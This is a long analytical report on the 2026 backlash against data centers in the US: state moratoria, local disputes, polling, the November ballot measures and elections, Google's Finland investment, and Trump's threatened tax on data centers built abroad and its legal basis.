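New York's moratorium bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and issued a narrower executive order instead. The order applies only to data centers of 50 MW or more and exempts those used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. Hochul expected the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, 2026). When she signed the order, large projects in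 the state, including data centers, were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). After the November election, a climate coalition was still asking Hochul to sign the bill (NY Renews, *Gov Hochul*, 2026).

The pause in Texas could affect far more construction, because so many developers want to build there. Governor Greg Abbott's audit requires developers to disclose who owns each project, what tax breaks it receives, and how much power and water it will use. The state will refuse to connect any project that does not comply (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to pause all data center permits until officials had the information they needed (Hawkins, *Gov. Abbott orders pause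 for all data centers*, 2026). Abbott did not oppose data centers in general, and the audit could help serious developers by clearing speculative requests out of the queue.

### The complaints and the replies

Higher electricity bills are the complaint with the widest reach, because they affect people who live far from any data center. Data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the Pew Research Center reported a projection that their use would grow 133 percent by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. The independent monitor of PJM's power markets attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of the cost of reserving power plants for 2025–26. Utilities pass that cost on to their customers.

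A trade group for data center companies replied that its members are committed to protecting household customers and making the grid more reliable, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*. The industry's better argument is that a large customer helps pay for power lines that households would otherwise pay for alone. Supporting this, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But households benefit this way only while there is spare capacity. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, concluded in December 2024 that data centers there were paying their share under existing rates, but estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Residents therefore have better reason to worry about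 future bills than to blame data centers for every past increase.

People object to data centers' water use more strongly than the average data center justifies. Craig Kreutzberg, who organizes against a 1.8-million-square-foot complex in Lyon Township, Michigan, told Michigan Public that it was "infuriating" for data centers to consume millions of gallons as part of business as usual. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. Developers reply that they can recirculate their cooling water, which is true of some designs but usually takes more electricity. A town with one well field needs to know how much water the proposed building would draw on the hottest day, which a national average doesn't show and developers don't always disclose. Urbano noted that by September Texas was penalizing companies that failed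 to report their water use.

Noise bothers fewer people but is hard to escape for those living nearby. It comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from backup generators during tests and outages. JLARC found that nearly a third of Virginia's data centers stood near homes, but that the noise rarely exceeded legal limits. Developers cite those limits, but most noise ordinances deal with loud parties and traffic, and a constant low hum can disturb people without exceeding the limits. Building farther from homes solves most of the problem, which is one reason developers look for large rural sites.

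Those sites are often farms. A thousand campuses as large as OpenAI's in Abilene would cover only about 0.1 percent of American farmland, but for the neighbors the change is permanent, and they receive none of the purchase price. Developers can fairly reply that farmers often want to sell, as most of those who received offers in Mason County, Kentucky, did. A rezoning dispute may therefore set a farmer who wants to retire against neighbors who bought their homes for the view.

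The opponents have the better case on secrecy. Developers have commercial reasons to keep a site search quiet, but those reasons are much weaker once they ask for a public vote. Residents cannot judge the demand for power or water if they do not know who will use the building or how. Secrecy also seems to harm developers, since Relae lists a lack of transparency among the main issues in the third quarter's cancellations.

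Tax breaks for data centers can benefit a county while hurting its state. Texas exempts 121 facilities from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers and other equipment, which the state comptroller expects to cost the state $3.2 billion over two years, according to Blockport's *Texas tells data centers to pay for grid upgrades*. The county can still collect property tax on very expensive buildings and equipment, unless it has waived that too. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, JLARC found that the centers supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. Companies say they would build elsewhere without the exemptions, which may be true of any one state but does not show that states gain when they all offer them.

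Supporters also promise economic growth and jobs, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a Rockefeller Institute policy brief. Most of the work is in construction. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and about 50 afterward, roughly half of them contractors. Regions that keep building, such as northern Virginia, can employ electricians for years, but a rural county with one project should expect a busy year or two and then very few jobs, so its main lasting benefit is tax revenue.

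### Stopped: St. Charles, Missouri

In 2025 the developer CRG wanted to build a data center on about 440 acres in St. Charles, a city northwest of St. Louis. It called the plan Project Cumulus and would not name the company that would use the data center. The land lay near wells that supply the city's drinking water, and residents worried that fuel for the backup generators could leak into the wells. CRG needed the city's permission, which meant public hearings, and residents attended them in large numbers.

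CRG withdrew the application in August, before the city council could decide. It faced a hostile vote and had not told residents who the data center was for. The city never had to show that the project would pollute the wells. The council then voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on data centers, one of the first in the country.

### Built: Saline Township, Michigan

Related Digital wanted to build a data center on farmland in Saline Township, which has about 2,000 people and is near Ann Arbor. In September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the land. Within days the company and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding data centers altogether.

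The township settled in October, allowing the developer to build in return for payments to the community and limits on noise and water use. Later that month the public learned that the site would be part of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and Oracle. The local utility, DTE, needed state approval for contracts to supply 1.4 GW, more than the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw. In December the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the contracts with conditions, but did not hold the full hearing that opponents and the state's attorney general had wanted. Construction went ahead on what Fortune describes as a $16 billion project.

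Opponents in Saline Township got the vote they wanted, but the refusal gave the developer a decision to challenge in court, and a long lawsuit would have been expensive for such a small township. Opponents in St. Charles never got a vote because CRG withdrew first, so it had no refusal to challenge. State law and the developer's willingness to sue can therefore matter more than how many residents object.

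### What the polls found

In September 2025, a Heatmap poll found that 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center near their home, slightly more than would oppose one. Late that year, nearly half of Ipsos survey respondents did not want one nearby, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. By June 2026, about seven in ten respondents in Heatmap's polling were opposed, Fortune (2026) reported that month. Gallup also found that 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their communities, according to McGuireWoods. TechRadar reports a lower figure, 59 percent, for a similar question.

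Some of the difference may come from the wording, since people asked about an "AI data center" may be more likely to answer based on their opinion of AI than people asked about a "data center". People who do not want one in their own community may still be happy for more to be built elsewhere in the country, so these polls do not show majority support for a national ban.

Opposition came from both parties. Data Center Watch found that legislators of both parties had proposed statewide moratoria, and the two governors who ordered statewide pauses were a Democrat in New York and a Republican in Texas.

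## Data centers in the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters had also favored limits in all six measures decided earlier in the year, bringing the 2026 total to 46 out of 47.

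Bragg's November 20 article gives a higher total. It credits Ballotpedia with a count of 53 measures in 13 states through November, 52 of which went in favor of limits. Ballotpedia may have found more measures in the intervening two weeks. Outside California and Virginia, it normally covers local measures only in state capitals and the 100 largest cities, according to its *Local ballot measure elections in 2026*, so it can easily miss measures in small towns. Someone may also have counted the six earlier votes twice, since 41 plus 6 plus 6 is 53. Under either explanation, only one measure went against limits.

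### What was on the ballot

The table sorts the 41 November measures by what they would have done, using Bonatesta's breakdown.

| Proposal | Measures | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Require voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
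| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Introduce zoning in unincorporated areas | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Rezone land for a data center | 4 | Ohio | Failed |
| Allow data centers in a designated area | 1 | Nevada | Failed |
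| Uphold terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, called it the epicenter of the movement. Seventeen of the measures were bans, most of them partial, and only three were moratoria. Nine of the 41 had no legal force. At least one Kansas measure banned a type of battery storage, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Some early reports misdescribed the measures, including Curi's *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (2026), which said voters had approved "dozens of data center moratoriums".

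The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Bloomberg reported in a headline, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), that only one town had voted in favor of data centers. That is a generous reading, since Harwood's voters declined to add a step to the approval process, and some may have been thinking of other kinds of development.

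### What the measures changed

Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure on the future of a former industrial site where a developer has proposed an $8 billion data center. The city now needs voters' approval to sell the site, lease it or approve its development for any project costing more than $450 million. The measure did not reject the data center, but the project would need approval in a second vote.

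Grove City, Ohio, adopted a more general rule. Any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 MW or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day needs voter approval. A hyperscale AI center would easily exceed the power limit, though a small traditional data center might not. The measure also set enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the four measures all concerned one proposed $6 billion data center, for which the city had rezoned four parcels. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four rezonings. The vote, like a council's refusal to rezone, applies only to those parcels.

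Two of the earlier contests were lopsided. Monterey Park's ban won 86 percent of the vote, and Port Washington's rule on tax incentives won 66 percent. The Port Washington rule covers tax incremental districts, in which a city uses growth in property tax revenue to pay a project's costs. It applies to any district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above that amount, whether or not the project is a data center.

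### Where voters got a say

The places that voted on data centers were not a random sample of the country, because towns that are content with theirs rarely hold a vote. Most measures reach a local ballot because residents are angry enough to collect signatures or because officials expect opposition.

Some places with strong opposition also had no measure on the ballot. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed the ordinance that residents had petitioned against, which left nothing to vote on. In Ohio, a statewide vote would have been much better evidence of what residents think. Campaigners got permission in March to seek one on banning data centers above 25 MW and needed 413,487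 signatures by July, but the proposal did not reach the November ballot, and all 41 measures that did were local.

The 40 wins out of 41 do not imply near-unanimous support, because a measure needs only a majority. In August, pollsters at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 American adults about data centers, and 65 percent opposed building them in their own communities. If opinion were about the same everywhere, limits would win in almost every town, even if someone chose the towns at random. The result is therefore about what one would expect from the polls, and it adds less new information than it first appears to.

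The wording of the questions does not explain the results either, since people were not simply voting no. Redbud Consulting's online tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), separates measures in which a "yes" restricts data centers from those in which a "yes" allows them. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported them.

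### Governors, other candidates and utility regulators

Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Many of their platforms included restrictions on data centers, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

The Texas governor's race mattered most to developers, because the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the state to supply 41 percent of new American data center capacity in 2028. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat, had called on Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Abbott ordered his own pause in August. Hinojosa then campaigned on keeping a moratorium until the state had passed laws on water, electricity,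 air and property rights, in a legislative session that ends in mid-2027. Hinojosa won, but both candidates supported some kind of pause by November, so the race was a poor test of whether Texans wanted one.

In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate, David Crowley, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. Under pressure from his Republican opponent to take a harder line, he came to support a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Two days after winning, he described milder ideas to the Associated Press: more disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support before a project goes ahead, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers from energy costs.

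The winners in Ohio and Georgia also favor restrictions, though Curi reported that the form these would take was not yet clear. The loser in Ohio was Vivek Ramaswamy, a billionaire who had put millions into the race, according to Herrera (2026) in the Fortune article *Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting bigger*.

Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it examined supported stronger regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported bans or moratoria. These numbers are useful for predicting policy but much less useful for explaining the election, because they leave out the losing candidates. If most of those candidates also wanted stricter rules, as Crowley's opponent did, the issue could not have separated winners from losers.

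Two other Texas Democrats campaigned prominently on data centers. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, although that decision belongs to the Texas legislature. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986, had heard everywhere from ranchers worried about their water, and said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory. Candidates may be biased about why they won, but concern about water could plausibly have changed ranchers' votes.

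The clearest case of a data center hurting politicians at the polls is in Utah. A proposed project in Box Elder County helped unseat the president of the state Senate and two county commissioners, according to KSL. Voters there could blame specific officials for the project.

Utility regulators have more direct power over data centers than most of these officials, because they approve electricity rates. Ruddock counts regulatory agencies among the bodies the election reshaped. Voters elect the regulators in some states, including Georgia and Arizona. In others, including Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin, the governor appoints them to staggered terms, so a new governor gains influence over utilities only gradually.

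### How much the issue moved votes

Several journalists described the results as a revolt. Curi wrote that voters had shown "deep distrust of the AI race", and quoted Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups for AI safety and called the results "an AI earthquake". Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, saw hatred of data centers as the main lesson of the night. In October, the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Will Voters Punish Politicians for Data Centers?* (2026), had reported that data centers were a central, if not the central, political issue in the Midwest, and that Ohio and Michigan might test whether voters would punish politicians over them. On election night, the Journal reported that voters were rejecting data centers in ballot measures.

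The publication Transformer was more skeptical. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, "except for certain local races and ballot measures." The polls support this. Just before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the country's most important problem.

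Democrats also had many other advantages. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Democrats gained nearly everywhere, even winning Senate seats in South Carolina and Iowa, so their gains in Ohio and Michigan are weak evidence about the effect of data centers. A fairer test would compare the shift in the vote in counties with a disputed project to the shift in similar counties without one.

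The best argument on the other side is campaign spending. Campaigns paid more than $380 million for television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the ad tracker AdImpact. Campaigns test their messages and would be unlikely to spend so much on one that had no effect. But an ad that mentions data centers may really be about electricity bills, which far more people worry about. Three days after the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) similarly argued in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

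Carson also argued that a small group of voters who feel strongly about an issue can decide an election. That is true in a close race, as the politics of guns and abortion have shown. The argument is less persuasive for an election that Democrats won by such wide margins, though it could still hold for individual seats.

The University of Massachusetts pollsters suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt the party. Their August survey found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Most of those Democrats would have voted for their party anyway. The Republicans and independents who opposed them could have changed the result, but a survey taken in August cannot show how they voted in November.

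*Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reported that people in the technology industry denied the results were a repudiation of data centers. Their view is plausible for the candidate races, since a vote for a Democrat may simply have been a vote against Trump. It is less plausible for the ballot measures, which carried no party label, so a Republican in Ohio could vote to ban data centers without helping a Democrat. Trump attributed his party's defeat to his absence from the ballot, saying the result would have been "a whole different story" with him on it, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026).

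Voters elected many people who have promised to slow data center construction. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, according to Hashim. Curi estimated that nearly two thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could be delayed, most of it in Texas. Nearly all the data centers due in 2027 may avoid delays because most are already under construction. Most political analysts did not expect Democrats to block new data centers permanently.

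## From Google's Finland plan to the threat of November 20, 2026

Seven weeks before the midterm elections, Trump publicly objected to Google's plan to build data centers in Finland. When he threatened the tax in November, his only example was a company that wanted to build there.

### Google's plan and its reasons

On September 9, 2026, Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion, about $15 billion, in Finland during 2027 and 2028. It plans three new data centers in the north, at Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala, and an expansion of its existing one at Hamina, on the south coast. Google bought a former paper mill in Hamina in 2009. It cools the computers there with seawater and pipes their waste heat to local homes and businesses. The plan is the company's largest single investment in Europe, according to Google (2026).

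Google did not say how much power the new sites would draw. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, $15 billion would pay for about 340 MW of server power, a third of what the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site can use. Though big for Finland, the project is small for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in a single quarter, according to *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas* (Ehsan, 2026). At that rate, the Finnish plan would be less than 4 percent of Alphabet's capital spending over two years.

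Google arranged the power supply at the same time. It signed a 22-year contract with the energy company Fortum to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant, which supplies about 10 percent of Finland's electricity. Google says the plant could not run beyond 2030 without the investment the contract supports. Google also agreed to buy power from more wind farms, bringing the new wind capacity it supports in Finland to 629 MW, and contracted for a 94 MW battery near Kajaani that should start operating in late 2027. Google and Fortum will also look into new reactors at Loviisa, but they have signed only a memorandum of understanding. The wind farms add to Finland's supply, while the nuclear contract mostly preserves power that other customers already use.

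Bikash Koley, the vice president in charge of Google's infrastructure, wrote in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment* (2026) that the investment would help meet growing demand for services such as Search, Maps and the AI model Gemini. Google said it chose northern sites because they can use existing power lines close to carbon-free generation. The head of Fingrid, which runs the national grid, welcomed the choice because the north produces a lot of power and has room on its lines for large customers. Lehto pointed out in *Google to invest $15 billion in AI infrastructure and buy nuclear power* that freezing air is also a cheap way to cool servers.

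### Trump's explanation

Trump gave a different reason in a September 14 post on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland only because it found permits too difficult to get in the United States, according to the Finnish newspaper Kaleva's report *Trump* (2026). He was unhappy about this and wanted Google to change its mind. In the same post, he predicted that AI and data centers would drive more economic growth than anything in history, and he dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world as a hoax.

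Neither Google's press release announcing the plan nor Koley's post mentions American permits. Permits may still have played a part, since a company that needs approvals from American officials has little to gain by complaining publicly about the process.

Trump's explanation is also partly true. American grid connections can take years, while northern Finland has spare capacity now. But permitting is just one cause of the American delays, and Google has been in Finland since 2009, long before American towns began to reject data centers. The word "only" is the hardest part of Trump's claim to defend, since Google would still have European customers to serve if every American county approved its projects.

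Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, told reporters the next day that he was "not very worried". He did not think Google would withdraw, because it had already made large contracts and commitments. He also argued that the investment benefited both countries. He took the post as a message to Americans about improving conditions for investment at home, according to Suopanki (2026), in *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*.

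### Work halted at Muhos and Kajaani

Google soon had more trouble with Finnish regulators than with Trump. By early October, excavators were at work on more than 300 hectares (740 acres) of cleared forest in Muhos, a rural municipality of about 8,800 people. That area is nearly the size of OpenAI's whole site in Abilene, Texas. The Finnish Association for Nature Conservation asked the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority to suspend the work while the agency investigated whether Google had needed an environmental impact assessment before felling the trees. The association's chair, Hanna Halmeenpää, said satellite images showed that loggers had also cut areas that should have been preserved. Google replied that it had followed the Forestry Act and that its nature surveys had protected the most valuable areas, according to The Express Tribune's *Finnish town braces for change from Google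 data centres* (2026).

Later that month the agency sided largely with the association. Hong (2026) reported in *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers* that the agency had told Google's subsidiary, Tuike Finland, to suspend all preparatory work with significant environmental effects at Muhos and Kajaani until the required assessments were finished. The Guardian estimated that Google had by then cleared 250,000 trees at Muhos. Tommi Muilu, who heads the agency's environmental department, said that crews had also stripped topsoil, built roads and altered ditches. An assessment is supposed to examine such changes beforehand.

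It is not clear how strong the agency's instruction was. Hong writes that the notice "requires" Google to stop, but the agency's headline uses *kehottaa*, a Finnish verb closer to "urges". The notice did not cancel the project. Google could continue with planning, measurements, soil surveys and other easily reversed work, and the notice did not cover Vaala or Hamina. So in late October two of the four sites were on hold, a few months before the investment period was due to begin. If the assessments are quick, Google may lose little time.

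The project has also met public opposition much like that in the United States. A citizens' initiative for stricter control of data centers collected more than 50,000 signatures in three days, enough to guarantee it a review, and had over 96,000 by October 23. Its supporters want the government to regulate data centers' access to the grid, as Ireland does, and to charge them a fee that compensates the public for the resources they use. Some people in Muhos are more welcoming. A farmer whose land is a few kilometers from the site told the news agency AFP that he was "fairly positive" about the project but concerned about its energy use, and a nurse hoped that the jobs would persuade young people to stay.

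### The press conference

On November 20 Trump had just returned from Asia, where he had met the Chinese and Russian presidents, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. He opened a White House news conference by talking about data centers, with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. The conference lasted nearly an hour and a half and also covered tariffs, inflation and air traffic control, according to *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

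Trump first said that his administration would not let companies put data centers in foreign countries. He immediately contradicted this by saying that companies "can" build abroad, but that the government would put "a tremendous tax on them". He also promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that tried, Daly and Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

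Trump mentioned a ban, a tax and penalties without saying how they fit together. Inquisitr took him to mean a tax and not a complete ban, which is the natural reading because he corrected himself in that sentence. But his example suggests a ban. According to Mollman, Trump said his administration would not allow a data center that a company wanted to build in Finland, which would leave nothing to tax. He did not name the company, but given his September post, he was almost certainly referring to Google.

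Trump called his announcement "a breaking story" and said he had not told his own officials about it. "But I'm telling them now," he added. Many of them were in the room, so the people who would have to write the policy were hearing about it at the same time as the reporters.

The rest of his argument was about keeping the lead in AI, which he calls "super intelligence", or SI. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said, comparing data centers to chipmaking, whose move abroad he called "very destructive to our country" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). He was confident that companies could find room at home. If they would not build in Texas or California, he said, they would go to West Virginia, and many other places wanted them "badly" (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). He did not say whether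 he meant the local governments there or their residents, though voters had shown in the elections two weeks earlier that the two can disagree.

### What Trump left open

Trump named no rate, start date or company. He also did not say whether he would ask Congress, which has the constitutional power to impose federal taxes, or try to act alone.

The government could tax a data center's construction cost, equipment, electricity use or revenue, and the bill would vary widely depending on which it chose. Using Epoch AI's figures for typical costs, an illustrative 10 percent tax on a gigawatt of server power would come to $4.4 billion if it covered everything, but only $1.4 billion if it left out the computing hardware. A tax on revenue would be harder to calculate, because the same data center may serve customers in many countries and train models that earn money elsewhere.

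**Who counts as the builder.** Technology companies own some of their data centers and rent space in others, often from specialists such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Ehsan asks whether the tax would apply to rented space, and whether it would reach foreign subsidiaries or only American parent companies. The question about subsidiaries matters for Google's Finnish sites, which a local subsidiary is developing. If the tax applied only to buildings that American companies put up themselves, they could pay a foreign landlord to build and then move in. Such a tax could cover Google's plan in Finland but not the much larger Abu Dhabi campus, which G42 is already building for American operators under roughly this arrangement.

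Taxing foreign data centers that are already running would raise money but come too late to change where companies built them. Microsoft alone added 24 data centers on five continents in the quarter that ended in September. If existing sites were exempt, the government would still have to decide how to treat projects that are planned or half built. In October, for example, Amazon's cloud division announced it would invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, part of it in data centers.

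Trump's remarks suggest that he was thinking mainly of AI, but AI data centers are difficult to separate from others. Deutscher notes that Amazon's foreign sites contain many of the chips used for AI but also run ordinary business software, and that some of the sites are older than large language models. A tax on every data center would also cover foreign customers' websites, payroll systems and stored files, which have little to do with the race against China.

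He did not say whether friendly countries would be exempt either, but his example, Finland, suggests they would not be. Finland belongs to NATO and the European Union, and few countries seem safer for American computers. At the same news conference, he said the United States would join a new AI program with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "We're keeping it in this country." But he did not say whether the Commerce Department's July rule easing chip exports to the UAE would remain in force.

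### "China will take all of them"

Trump said he would not allow data centers to go to other countries "because China will take all of them". His meaning is not obvious, and he did not explain how a tax on American companies would stop China from doing so.

Taken literally, Trump's statement meant that China would gain control of American data centers abroad. This is the least likely reading, because the host government has the most power over a foreign data center, and in his example the host is Finland. A hostile country could destroy a data center from a distance, as Iran tried to do in the Gulf, but that would not give it control of the data center.

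He may have meant that Chinese companies would end up using the computers. According to press reports cited by Deutscher, Chinese technology companies have been training AI models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia, which gets around American limits on selling advanced chips to China. On November 16, four days before the press conference, the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to those chips. The Financial Times reported that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response.

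The tax would be a clumsy way to deal with the same problem. Customers reach rented computers through a network, so Chinese companies' access depends on whom the operator accepts as a customer, wherever the building is. Washington can also regulate American operators more easily than foreign ones. If American operators built less in Malaysia, local companies might build more and be less careful about whom they rented to.

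A related worry is that the chips could reach China. Rosenberg and Rainey point out that Trump spoke soon after news that Nvidia processors had ended up there despite a law against selling them. Sending fewer chips abroad would leave fewer to divert, so a tax might help a little. But a company like Google or Amazon needs its chips for its own data centers and would notice if they disappeared. Smugglers would find it easier to buy from resellers or through front companies, and a tax on hyperscalers would not apply to those sales.

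Trump's comparison with chipmaking suggests another meaning, that China would take over the data center industry as Asian manufacturers took over much of the chip industry. The evidence is against this, at least for now. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites is not enough to compare the countries, and China could spread its computing over many smaller sites, but the reason for the gap applies throughout China. The country has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work with the same power. Trump said at the press conference that the United States was ten years ahead of China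 in chipmaking. China is badly placed to attract American data centers while export controls keep the most advanced chips out, and building a Google data center in Finland does not shift the industry toward China.

China could more plausibly take over foreign customers if American companies stopped building for them. The administration started its export program to prevent that, so on this reading the tax would help China. However, the shortage of Chinese chips would limit how quickly Huawei could take on those customers.

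None of these readings makes the tax a good fit for the reason Trump gave. Bragg observed that Trump seemed torn between praising Xi and warning about China, so he may not have had a precise danger in mind. Trump also stated a simpler aim, "We want them to build it here." A tax on foreign sites makes sense as an attempt to achieve that, whether or not it would work. Orpo had understood the September post similarly, as a message about investment in the United States.

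### Markets, companies and Washington

Shares in the companies most exposed to the threat fell that day, but so did technology shares generally. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had already fallen about 9 percent since November 4.

| Company | Main exposure | Share price, November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Owns Google, whose Finnish plan Trump had criticized | −2.70% |
| Microsoft | Builds data centers on five continents | −2.77% |
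| Amazon | Runs cloud data centers worldwide | −4.10% |
| Equinix | Rents out data center space worldwide | −4.89% |
| Digital Realty | Rents out data center space worldwide | −6.63% |

Ehsan, who reported these figures, could not tell how much of the decline was due to Trump. Shares of the two landlords, whose main business is renting out space around the world, fell the most, as one would expect if investors took the threat seriously. Alphabet's shares fell the least, even though it owns the only project Trump had singled out. But this does not show that investors ignored him, because Finland is a small part of Alphabet's spending. One day of falling prices across the industry is not enough to measure the effect of the threat.

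Deutscher thought a significant tax might lead some companies to revise their plans, but they cannot calculate the cost of a tax that has no rate, base or start date. They also have to consider whether it would last, because a data center can operate for decades and Trump's term ends in January 2029, only weeks after Google's two-year investment period in Finland.

On November 19, the day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects, and sent it to the House. Trump praised the bill at the press conference. In his September post, he had complained that building in the United States takes too many approvals, and the bill addresses that complaint much more directly than a tax on foreign data centers would.

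The White House did not immediately respond when reporters asked for details of the tax. Its summary of the press conference repeated Trump's remarks on data centers, but Stan found no policy in any of the White House's releases that day.

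## The legal means of penalizing data centers abroad

Trump cannot tax American companies for building data centers abroad unless Congress agrees, but he may be able to use export controls to stop them from building. An American company's data center in Finland needs no U.S. permit, and nothing it produces passes through U.S. customs. However, the company files U.S. tax returns, and the data center's chips are subject to U.S. export law even if they ship directly from a factory in Taiwan. The Commerce Department decides where the chips may go and can change its rules in days.

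### A tax passed by Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the framers gave no part of that power to the executive branch. The Treasury can interpret existing tax laws but cannot create a new tax. Bills to raise revenue must start in the House of Representatives, but the Senate may amend them and has sometimes replaced nearly all of their text with its own.

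A tax on data centers built abroad could apply to Google's in Finland. The United States already taxes American companies on much of what they earn abroad. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in foreign companies, based on profits those companies had not paid out.

The Constitution limits the form the tax could take. Congress must divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on a few companies. A yearly tax on the value of a data center in Finland might therefore fail in court. A tax on the data center's income, or on building it, would be safer. Congress also cannot tax exports, so a tax based on the value of servers shipped from Texas to Finland would be risky.

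Lack of time is a bigger obstacle to the tax than the Constitution. Republicans control both houses only until January 3, 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, more than the Republicans have. A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass a tax with a simple majority, but both houses must first adopt a budget resolution, and the tax still had no rate or definition in late November.

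From January, Democrats will control the House committee that writes tax bills. Some may like taxing large technology companies. But many Democrats won after promising to restrict data centers at home, and this tax is meant to bring more data centers to American towns. They could also ask for something in return, such as binding rules on who pays for the electricity.

### The advantage domestic sites already have

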